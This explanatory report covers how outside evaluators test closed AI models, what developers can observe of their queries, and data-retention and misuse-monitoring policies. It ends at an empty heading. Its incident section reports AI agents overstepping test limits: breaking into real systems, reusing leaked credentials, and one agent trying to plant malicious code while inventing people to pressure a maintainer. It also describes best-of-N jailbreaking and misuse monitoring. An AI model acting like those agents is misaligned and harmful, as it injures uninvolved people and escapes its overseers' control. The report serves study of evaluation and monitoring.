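# What AI developers can see of outside evaluators' tests, and what that does to the evaluators' independence

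## What is external AI evaluation, and what would make it independent?

External AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people who do not work for its developer, the company that trained it. The evaluator may be a government institute, a non-profit, a university group or one researcher with an account. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves, so evaluators have to test these closed models by sending questions to machines that somebody else controls.

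The main reason for wanting outside tests is that companies tend to be lenient judges of their own products. At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Developers accept at least part of this argument. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, lists three possible benefits of outside assessment: more confidence in a company's safety claims, independent methods, and expertise that the company lacks.

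### Who tests, and what a test consists of

Two government bodies test frontier models, the most capable of their day, before release and by agreement with the developers. They are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

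Outside government, the Californian non-profit METR measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can finish on its own, and Apollo Research in London looks for deception by models. Benchmark keepers maintain one fixed test, put many models through it and publish the scores. One well-known benchmark is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

Tests of AI models have much the same parts everywhere, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes them. It is guidance for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten such institutes that includes UK AISI and CAISI. The evaluator picks the items, which are questions or tasks, and writes the prompt that presents each item to the model. The evaluator also chooses settings, such as how much the model may reason before answering. A scoring rule then turns each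 answer into a mark. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, while longer answers often go to a second AI model that follows a written marking guide. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators run each item several times and report the uncertainty.

Much of the work goes into elicitation, the search for prompts and settings that bring out what the model can do. A poor prompt makes a capable model look weak, which is a serious error if the evaluator is testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon. To keep this search from inflating the score, the network's guidance recommends tuning on one portion of the test items, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and keeping the rest for the final run.

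Suppose an evaluator has 500 questions. It tries five prompts on 400 of them, then runs the last 100 ten times each. After these 3,000 requests, the machine that runs the model has received every question, 400 of them in five wordings. The evaluator can keep the answer key private. It can also keep the marking guide private, unless the second model that does the marking also runs on a developer's servers.

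Evaluators also do red-teaming, in which they try to break a model's safeguards. Propensity tests measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Uplift studies measure whether people do a task better with the model than with another tool, such as a search engine.

### Why the test usually runs on the developer's machines

Model weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the training cost of the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. It gives two further reasons for guarding the weights: national security, and the misuse that would follow if a model were available without its safeguards. Running a frontier model also takes many specialised processors, which few evaluators own.

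Developers therefore give evaluators access to the model without handing it over, usually through an API, an interface that lets one computer send requests to another over a network. Evaluators are in a poor position to ask for more. They test under voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes their terms can walk away without penalty, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. They also warn that a badly drafted legal duty could shift the advantage to evaluators and put the model's weights at risk. A year later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described outside access as dependent on the developer's discretion.

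A test can run on the developer's machines however much access the evaluator has. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by depth. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, and white-box access opens the model's full internal workings. The weights can stay on the developer's servers in all three cases, which Charnock and colleagues recommend as a way to limit theft. The developer can therefore see as much of the evaluator's work as the evaluator sees of the model, even when the evaluator has deep access.

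A different classification is needed for that second view. An access mode is defined by whose machines run the model and whose run the test. There are six worth separating:

- API access: the evaluator sends requests over a network to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's servers.
- On-site access: the evaluator works on the developer's premises or inside its internal systems.
- Embedded access: an outside evaluator is stationed inside the developer for weeks or longer, with a view of internal systems.
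- Intermediary access: a neutral third body sees both sides' material and passes each side only what it needs.
- Secure-enclave access: model and test meet in a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read.
- Evaluator-hosted access: the evaluator runs the weights on machines it controls, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

### Five things a developer's control can touch

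Independence here means that the developer does not control which tests the evaluator chooses, how it runs them, what it concludes or what it publishes. This is too broad to check all at once, so this report divides it into the five parts below. No law or standard divides it in exactly this way.

1. Secrecy of the test. An evaluator has this when it decides who sees the questions and answers. If test items get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may show memory where it seems to show skill. Fear of this already shapes what benchmark keepers do. The keepers of ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles, unpublished but exposed to commercial APIs, and held their fully private set back, as Bucknall and colleagues recount.

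2. Secrecy of its purpose. Questions give away what the questioner suspects. Forty prompts that probe whether a model goes easy on its maker's chief executive would tell any reader at the company what the evaluator was after, and they would do so even if nobody ever trained on them. The people under scrutiny would then have a warning, a tip-off, before the evaluator had a finding.

3. Control of time and volume. The evaluation window is the period in which the developer lets an evaluator use a model, and a rate limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues note. With so little time evaluators mostly reuse tests they already have, because they cannot design new ones or rerun the ones that failed.

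4. Certainty about which model is answering. Over an API the evaluator sees a model's name and its replies, and takes the link between them on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists providers that swap in weaker models under heavy load without notice, and updates in the middle of an evaluation that spoil the earlier results. These sound like the accidents of a busy service, but a developer could do the same on purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores. That will catch a fault in the service. It cannot help an evaluator whose doubt is about the published scores.

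5. Freedom to report. Much "external" auditing has been a hybrid in which the developer picks and pays the assessor, sets the scope and may be able to veto a bad result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes this from earlier research on audit practice and expects frontier AI to make it worse, since the tests are costly and often depend on privileged access.

An evaluator can have some of these without the others. A benchmark keeper with an ordinary paid account can publish whatever it likes but can't keep its tests secret from the developer. A team that works on-site for two months may have ample time and be sure which model it is testing, but may need the developer's consent for every sentence it publishes.

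### The mutual privacy problem

Developers also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne's paper is about this clash, which they call the mutual privacy problem and define using sets.

I_M is everything the developer (M, for model owner) knows, and I_E is everything the evaluator (E) knows. The two sets may overlap. Within what it knows, each side has a private set that it wants to keep from the other, P_M for the developer and P_E for the evaluator. The developer's privacy holds as long as nothing in P_M is also in I_E, and the evaluator's holds as long as nothing in P_E is also in I_M. Each side also has a required set, which it may demand from the other for the evaluation to go ahead. The evaluator's required set, R_E, lies inside I_M, and the developer's, R_M, lies inside I_E.

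A privacy problem exists when either the developer or the evaluator requires something the other wants to hide. When this is true of both, the problem is mutual.

By the paper's own definitions, the condition P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ means that the evaluator needs something the developer hides. The paper's prose mistakenly swaps the two, describing a developer that wishes to know something the evaluator would like to keep private. The symbols are correct, and the mistake doesn't affect the argument because the definition covers both directions.

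"Information" here covers facts, such as the model's architecture, and objects, such as the weights or a data set. It also covers knowledge of what the other party is doing and how, including the evaluator's purpose, and assurances, such as that the model under test is the one the public will get.

In a small example, the developer holds the weights w and a label v that identifies the exact model version. The evaluator holds 500 secret questions q and their answer key k. The developer's private set is P_M = {w}, and the evaluator's is P_E = {q, k}.

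Suppose first that the evaluator only wants to ask its questions over the API and know which version replied. Then R_E = {v}, and P_M ∩ R_E is empty, so the developer reveals nothing it wants to keep private. But the developer wants to be sure that the evaluator stays within the agreed bounds, and the easiest way to check is to read the requests. That makes R_M = {q}. Now P_E ∩ R_M = {q}, so only the evaluator has a privacy problem.

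The evaluator might respond by asking to run the model on its own machines, where nobody else can read the questions. Its required set grows to R_E = {v, w}, and P_M ∩ R_E = {w}. The developer now also has to worry about stolen weights, so it has more reason to supervise. If it still insists on seeing the questions, both intersections are non-empty, and each side requires something the other wants to protect.

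Changing what each side requires would resolve the conflict. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may not need to see the contents of a test, only to know that the evaluator behaved properly. If a trusted third party could vouch for that, the developer would require only an assurance a, so that R_M = {a}, and the overlap with P_E would disappear without anyone reading q. Similarly, an evaluator that wants to know whether two tests ran on the same model needs an identifier, and the paper suggests an arbitrary one that reveals nothing about the model's design.

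The formalism's problem conditions concern what each side demands, so they miss the most common case, in which an API gives the developer the questions without any demand. A developer could require nothing, leaving P_E ∩ R_M empty, and still hold all 500 questions in its stored records. This breaks the simpler condition that nothing in P_E should also be in I_M. Some developers promise certain customers zero data retention, meaning that they do not store the content of requests and answers. Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether evaluators get this promise, or whether anyone could check that a developer keeps it.

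When evaluators keep their tests secret, nobody else can tell a careful test from a sloppy one. The paper finds this objection compelling and offers two replies. An accreditation body could vet the evaluators, or secrecy could vary with the subject, so that tests touching national security stay private and the rest are open to inspection. Accreditation would require people to trust the accreditor instead, which seems reasonable only if the accreditor is independent of the developers.

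### The EU's definition of an independent evaluator

The European Union has set out in writing who counts as independent. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to comply. The Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed this meant 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, which also has the chapter's text.

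The chapter's glossary defines an "independent external" person or body as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company that signed the Code, or on its subsidiaries and associates. The person or body must also be otherwise free from that company's control "in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations", through means such as contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies.

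The glossary's definition covers about half of one of the five parts. Freedom to report includes freedom to reach a conclusion and freedom to publish it, and the definition covers only the first. An evaluator could form its view without interference, hand it to the developer under a confidentiality agreement and still qualify. The definition also does not address who sees the questions, who learns the purpose, which model replies, or the time and volume of testing allowed. An evaluator can therefore be fully "independent external" in the glossary's sense while the developer reads every request it sends. Other passages of the chapter fill some of these gaps, including a rule against storing or analysing test data without the evaluator's permission and a guideline of at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

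The definition also covers money, which the five parts leave out. It describes the evaluator, whereas the five parts describe the conditions of a particular test. Both matter, and an evaluator with no financial tie to a developer can still run a test that the developer controls entirely.

The word "operational" could extend the definition much further. An evaluator that can work only through the developer's servers, on dates the developer sets, is operationally dependent on the developer in the ordinary sense. If the European AI Office, which supervises these duties, read the word that way, hardly any evaluator of a closed model would count as independent. The drafters more likely meant shared staff and facilities, since they wrote the rule on test data for evaluators whose inputs and outputs the developer can store.

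## What does a developer see when an evaluator sends a query?

When an evaluator tests a model through an API, each question passes through several of the developer's systems before an answer comes back. The evaluator sees only the question and the answer. Developers publish their promises about data storage but few details of their internal systems. These systems differ from company to company, but most have similar stages, and each stage shows the developer something different.

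### The path of one request

Each request from the evaluator's script includes an API key, a secret string that the developer issues to an account. The account usually has a name, an email address and a payment method attached, and the request also includes the network address of the machine that sent it. So the developer can tell whose request it is before reading the text.

The rest of the request is the name of the model, the settings and the text, which includes the instructions to the model and the question. If the test lets the model use tools, the text also includes tool definitions, which describe the programs the model may call, such as a web search. These can reveal as much about the test as the questions do. For example, to test whether a model will switch off its own monitoring, an evaluator has to offer it a tool for doing so and describe that tool in plain words.

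An evaluator's query is encrypted in transit. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies TLS 1.2 or higher, the kind of encryption that protects online banking. This stops anyone listening on the network between the two parties from reading the query, but the developer can still read it because the server at the edge of its network holds the key that decrypts it. Some companies hire a network firm to run this edge, in which case that firm's machines also handle the readable text.

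A rate limiter then checks how much the account has used. It counts requests and tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the meaning of the text doesn't affect the count. A per-minute limit requires keeping these counts for only a minute, but they also go into the bill, and companies generally keep billing records for much longer, for accounting and in case a customer disputes a charge.

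Misuse classifiers are smaller AI models that score a prompt, an answer or both for signs of harm, and they can block a request. Anthropic runs them on all traffic, including traffic from customers with zero data retention, according to its *Covered Models*. A classifier needs the text only for a moment, but the label it produces, such as a category of harm, can be kept after the text is gone. Most customers will rarely trigger a classifier, but an evaluator testing whether a model would help with a cyberattack sends exactly the kind of requests that classifiers are built to detect.

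On the model server, software turns the text into tokens and loads them into the processor's memory beside the weights. The text is ordinarily readable there, because the model can only compute on the actual words. It stays in memory while the model answers, usually for seconds or minutes. Unless the server uses a secure enclave, only company policy and access controls prevent an engineer with enough access from copying the text during that time.

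The developer may also see more of the model's output than the evaluator does. Many models reason at length before they reply, and some developers send back only a summary of that reasoning, while the full version remains on their servers.

A cache is a temporary store that saves a server from repeating work. If 400 requests begin with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, the server can process the instructions once and reuse the result. The cache holds numbers computed from the text, typically for minutes or hours. Invoices often list cached tokens separately, and that count shows how long the shared instructions were.

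Finally, the developer may store the text, facts about the request, or both in its logs. No company has enough staff to read all the text it stores, so automated systems select what a person should review. This is a problem for safety evaluators, because the questions they most want to keep private are also the most likely to reach a human reviewer.

An evaluator who tests through an ordinary chat subscription has even weaker protection. Hundreds of contractors read excerpts of real ChatGPT conversations to help improve the product, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which relays an investigation by the news site 404 Media. A filter first removes names and contact details, and the contractors don't see usernames. This protects the evaluator's identity but leaves the test questions intact. The setting that makes conversations eligible for this review is on by default for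 the Free, Plus and Pro plans.

### What remains when the text is gone

Content means the text of the instructions, questions, tool definitions, reasoning and answers. Metadata means facts about a request, such as the account, the time, the model version and the number of input and output tokens. Classifier labels fall between the two, because software derives them from the text but a developer can keep them without keeping the text.

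Metadata can reveal a lot about a test. In this invented example, a small non-profit known for its work on biological weapons runs the 500-question test from the previous section (five sets of instructions on 400 questions, then ten runs of the other 100) under a zero-retention contract. The developer deletes every question and answer as promised, but keeps one line of metadata per request. Here are six of the 3,000 lines.

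| Request | Time | Tokens in | Tokens out | Classifier label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | 212 | 640 | none |
| 2 | 09:00:02 | 268 | 715 | biology |
| 3 | 09:00:04 | 237 | 590 | none |
| 401 | 09:13:20 | 472 | 655 | none |
| 402 | 09:13:22 | 528 | 802 | biology |
| 403 | 09:13:24 | 497 | 611 | none |

Request 401 is 260 tokens longer than request 1, and the same is true of requests 402 and 2, and 403 and 3. If the gap holds for all 400 pairs, the second block of requests almost certainly repeats the first block's questions with longer instructions (in this case, 410 tokens instead of 150). Three more blocks each have their own constant gap, which brings the total to five sets of instructions. In the last 1,000 requests, a new sequence of 100 lengths appears ten times. An analyst at the developer now knows the size of the test, how many prompts the evaluator tried and how many questions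 it held back for the final run.

The subject is nearly as easy to guess. Suppose 90 of the 400 questions are labeled biology, mostly the same 90 in every block, and the account belongs to a non-profit that works on biological weapons. The answers run to several hundred tokens, which suggests written explanations. Even if none of the text is kept, the developer can infer that the non-profit tested what the model knows about dangerous biology that morning.

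If the questions come from a public benchmark, the developer can identify it by counting the tokens in each question of its own copy and looking for the same sequence of lengths in the evaluator's queries. Suppose two unrelated questions have the same length one time in 50. Then ten unrelated questions in a row would all match by chance about one time in 10¹⁷. This doesn't work on a private test unless the developer kept a copy from an earlier run that wasn't covered by zero retention.

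Real records would be messier. Token counts can shift by one where the instructions meet the question, and an evaluator that sends its questions in random order prevents a simple comparison, although sorted lists of lengths would still be similar. A developer that keeps only daily totals can't see the pattern, only that one account sent 3,000 requests in a day, plus any labels. Deleting the content therefore protects the secrecy of the test but does much less to hide its purpose.

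### What zero data retention promises

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits what a provider keeps, but the provider's systems still analyse prompts and responses before discarding them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the fullest statement of the promise. For API customers it judges eligible, OpenAI says it does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, its staff cannot review them, and it does not train on business data unless the customer opts in.

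The promise has exceptions, and some of them affect evaluators in particular:

- US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as such, for staff to review and report.
- Some features need to store data in order to work. OpenAI's documentation lists stored conversations, files, "evals" and batches among those with different rules, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*. Evals and batches are the obvious features for anyone with thousands of test questions to run, so an evaluator could lose its protection just by picking the convenient tool.
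- Data that the model sends to outside services, such as a third party's tool server, falls under the third party's policy.
- The promise names prompts and responses, and metadata is neither. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to ask separately about metadata, safety signals and telemetry, the automatic measurements a service takes of itself.

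An evaluator can't check any of this from outside. An API returns the same answer whether or not the server has kept a copy of the question, and copying a few kilobytes takes no noticeable time. An evaluator could plant a unique phrase in its questions and look for it in the output of later models. Finding the phrase would mean someone had probably trained on the text, but even if it never appeared, the developer might still have stored the questions and its staff might have read them.

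Evidence that a developer keeps its promise to delete data has to come from people with inside access or from events that test the promise. One such event was the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts that a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. Saying this falsely during a lawsuit would be risky, so the statement is some evidence that the deletion is real, though much weaker evidence than an audit.

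### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Until June 2026, an evaluator with a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract could expect it to cover a developer's newest models. On 9 June, Anthropic made an exception for what it calls Mythos-class models. The first two were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners may use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic would keep all prompts to these models and all their outputs for 30 days. The rule overrode existing ZDR contracts for that traffic and allowed no opt-out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

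Anthropic's stated reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Each variation may look innocent or merely odd, and the attack shows only when software compares them. The document's other examples are espionage by states and data extortion campaigns.

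The argument is sound but incomplete, because an evaluator's elicitation work looks much the same in the logs as the activity the monitoring is meant to catch. For example, an evaluator may have permission to try five wordings of each of 400 dangerous questions to find the most effective prompt.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. Only a small set of approved reviewers can get access, and only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged something. A log records every access, and reviewers cannot alter or suppress the log. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible organisations can also hold their own encryption keys and see records of access.

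These protections are reasonable for ordinary business traffic, but they are weakest for flagged text, which would include much of a safety evaluator's work. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy and chooses at its own discretion how to flag it. The access log would record that an approved reviewer had opened a test, but it could not stop the reviewer from understanding what the test was for.

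The rule also applied to models that customers reached through cloud companies. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several developers, and it had kept prompts to all earlier Claude models inside Amazon's systems, where Anthropic never saw them. Evaluators could previously use Bedrock to put some distance between themselves and the developer. To use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, however, customers had to choose a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Amazon warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary".

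This first arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June Amazon reported that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models for all users, citing a US government export control directive. Both models later returned. According to Anthropic's help page, the retained data now stays with Amazon for Bedrock customers and with Google for Google Cloud customers. On Microsoft's Foundry service, a customer with zero retention has to open a separate subscription to use the models. Anthropic's description of human review makes no exception for data held in these clouds, so an evaluator can't assume that storing text at Amazon keeps it from Anthropic's reviewers.

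Customers objected at once. InfoQ quoted a German Reddit user who said the rule would be a deal-breaker for their company and probably for many others in Europe. Another user asked how hospitals could legally use the models, since their contracts covering health data were with Amazon, not Anthropic. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use, Willing reports, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test questions on Fable 5. Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow.

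### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 19 August that it would keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI accepts the same premise as Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* relays the company's example of several requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time without keeping something over time. "Zero retention" therefore has to mean that the text is kept outside storage the developer can read.

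OpenAI's post outlines the process. For customers with zero retention, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert and decides whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it using its own records. If the customer appeals, it can choose to send OpenAI the text.

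For an evaluator, this is much better than a 30-day copy on the developer's servers. The questions stay out of the developer's logs, so they can't leak from there into training. But a category and a severity, attached to a named account at a known time, are the same kind of clue as the biology label in the invented example. The appeal process is also a problem, because if OpenAI suspended the account during a test, the evaluator would have to abandon the test or explain it to the company it was testing.

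The post doesn't explain how the software reads text that OpenAI's staff can't. A scanner can't use encrypted text, so it must have the text in readable form at some point, wherever the text is stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes this objection to both companies, pointing out that "our employees can't see it" is a different claim from "our systems can't see it". OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and it probably has in mind the general approach that Tetali, who works at OpenAI, sets out in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Tetali argues for combining encryption with confidential computing, which runs software inside secure enclaves, and with remote attestation, in which the hardware proves to an outsider which program it is running. With those in place, a customer could in principle confirm that the scanner returns only a label. Without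 them, the customer has to trust OpenAI. Gogia similarly thinks that the architecture is entirely feasible and that the difficulty is in verifying it.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic stopped insisting on holding the data itself, though it still argued for monitoring over time (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the 30 days of text can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options that are off unless the customer switches them on.

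The system opened as a public beta on 23 November. Anthropic's Jon Turow, quoted in Metz's Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, says that Anthropic software, run by the cloud service, makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored text. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stays within its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

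When a scan finds something, it produces a "Safety Case". This lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the transcripts concerned, but no prompts or responses. The customer's security team uses the identifiers to find the text in its own storage. In September Anthropic described these flags as going directly to the customer. By November Turow was saying that Anthropic would also get an alert, though without access to the text behind it. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

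This makes sense for a bank, whose security staff can investigate a rogue employee or a stolen password and tell Anthropic they have dealt with it. But when an evaluator's requests are flagged, the suspicious activity is the evaluator's own work. To report back, the evaluator would have to tell the developer that the requests were a test, and quite possibly what kind of test.

The two companies' designs are now similar. Both leave the text with the customer, use software to scan it, and send the developer an alert. Anthropic has published a technical paper on its June rule, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found in September that it had given few technical details of EFS. At that point, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its software uses to judge something unsafe. With those criteria, evaluators could work out in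 advance which parts of a test would raise an alert.

### What is in force by December 2026

The 30-day rule is still Anthropic's default. At the end of November it covered versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Mythos and Fable. Customers who already have zero-retention terms keep them for older Claude models.

A business that wants to use the Fable models without leaving its text with Anthropic has two options. It can join the EFS beta, which runs on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's still to come. Or, if Anthropic finds it eligible, it can have ordinary ZDR for a limited time for its "own internal business applications", though Anthropic may change or withdraw this option. That restriction fits a bank's software better than an outsider's test meant for publication, so an evaluator would need Anthropic to interpret it generously.

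OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible customers for its most advanced models. It began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Zero data retention has not ended monitoring. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it monitors its frontier models in most external deployments.

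On 25 November OpenAI also started testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes how it processes prompts in isolated hardware that OpenAI's own engineers are supposed to be unable to look into. OpenAI has given no date for a general release. If the system works as intended, OpenAI would no longer be able to read the text at the model server, where it has always been readable. But OpenAI sells it in the same package as Private Safety Processing, so the company would presumably still learn the category and severity of anything its software flagged.

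## Why do developers want to watch evaluators' work?

Companies that serve AI models watch all their customers for misuse, the reason Anthropic gave for its 30-day rule. They have further reasons to watch evaluators, who often need a model with its safeguards switched off and give it tasks that would get an ordinary customer banned. An evaluator's mistake can hurt people who never agreed to take part in the test, and two evaluators made mistakes of this kind in the summer of 2026.

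### Two cyber tests that reached real systems

On 25 July 2026 UK AISI began a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own using tools. UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. It let the agents use the live internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Both choices were common practice, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

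In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted on the real internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

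The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were milder. In a post of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) says that the model used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public, and that it tried but failed to open a route into the test network through outside services.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and other developers, accidentally gave its agents internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a mock system to find hidden information. It had set up the test environment wrongly and told the agents that they had no internet access. In one test, the made-up name of the target happened to match a real domain. The model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular paused the tests, notified the people affected and added safeguards. It also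 reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes. It would allow internet access only with a specific justification, use monitoring that could block actions during a test, and design tests on the assumption that a capable model might go outside its limits. The new designs include checks that the agent can solve the task by the intended route, because a faulty prompt in some July runs had made that route appear impossible. By 1 October, UK AISI had made the changes and could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

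### Who noticed, and who should be watching

A developer that lends evaluators a model without its safeguards has good reason to monitor what the model does. It can also say it holds itself to the same standard. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolating a capable model is not enough, and it now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools.

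But the developers don't seem to have noticed either incident in outside tests. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July. UK AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and the institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI says it heard about this from UK AISI on 3 August. Neither Irregular nor UK AISI mentions a warning from a developer.

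The developers probably already had the relevant text. An agent works in a loop in which the model writes a command, the evaluator's machine runs it, and the result goes back to the model as more text. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran on OpenAI's servers, as is usual, those servers produced every command it gave. But the problem was hard to spot from there, because the classifiers most likely to flag it were off by agreement, and a permitted attack on a simulated network looks much like a forbidden attack on a real one. The evaluator knows which machines belong to the test and can see where the traffic is going.

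Each developer could also see only its own model. GPT-5.6 Sol's credential came from another developer's agent, and UK AISI found that one agent had left public messages and accounts that later agents used. Only UK AISI had the records of all 122 runs, so no developer could see that these events were connected.

Evaluators can't take much comfort from this. UK AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the test began, and nobody was watching the test as it ran. A small non-profit might have no security team, so the developer's monitoring could be its only alarm. This is the best argument for developer monitoring, and it is strongest for the evaluators with the least money.

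The July evidence still favours live monitoring by the evaluator, with a duty to tell the developer quickly. A developer could require this before switching off its classifiers. It would need proof that the evaluator's monitor works, which it could get by inspecting the set-up beforehand, without needing to read the test questions.

### OpenAI's review of third-party testing

In its 4 August post, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover how OpenAI identifies higher-risk tests and how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test, and establish a clearer process for reporting incidents. OpenAI and the evaluator can settle most of this before a test starts. Only monitoring could lead OpenAI to read more of an evaluator's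 work, and OpenAI doesn't specify in the post who would do it.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an outcome by December 2026, though it did publish other documents about outside testing. On 22 September it set out four areas for assessment and seven principles. Under the principles, developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), and access would stay within legal, security and intellectual-property limits (Punto Informatico, *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*). In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks).

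These documents are mainly about outsiders examining OpenAI's models and safeguards, often from inside the company. The problem in July was how an evaluator should contain a dangerous test on its own machines, and UK AISI has published more about that than OpenAI has.

### Trade secrets and agreed limits

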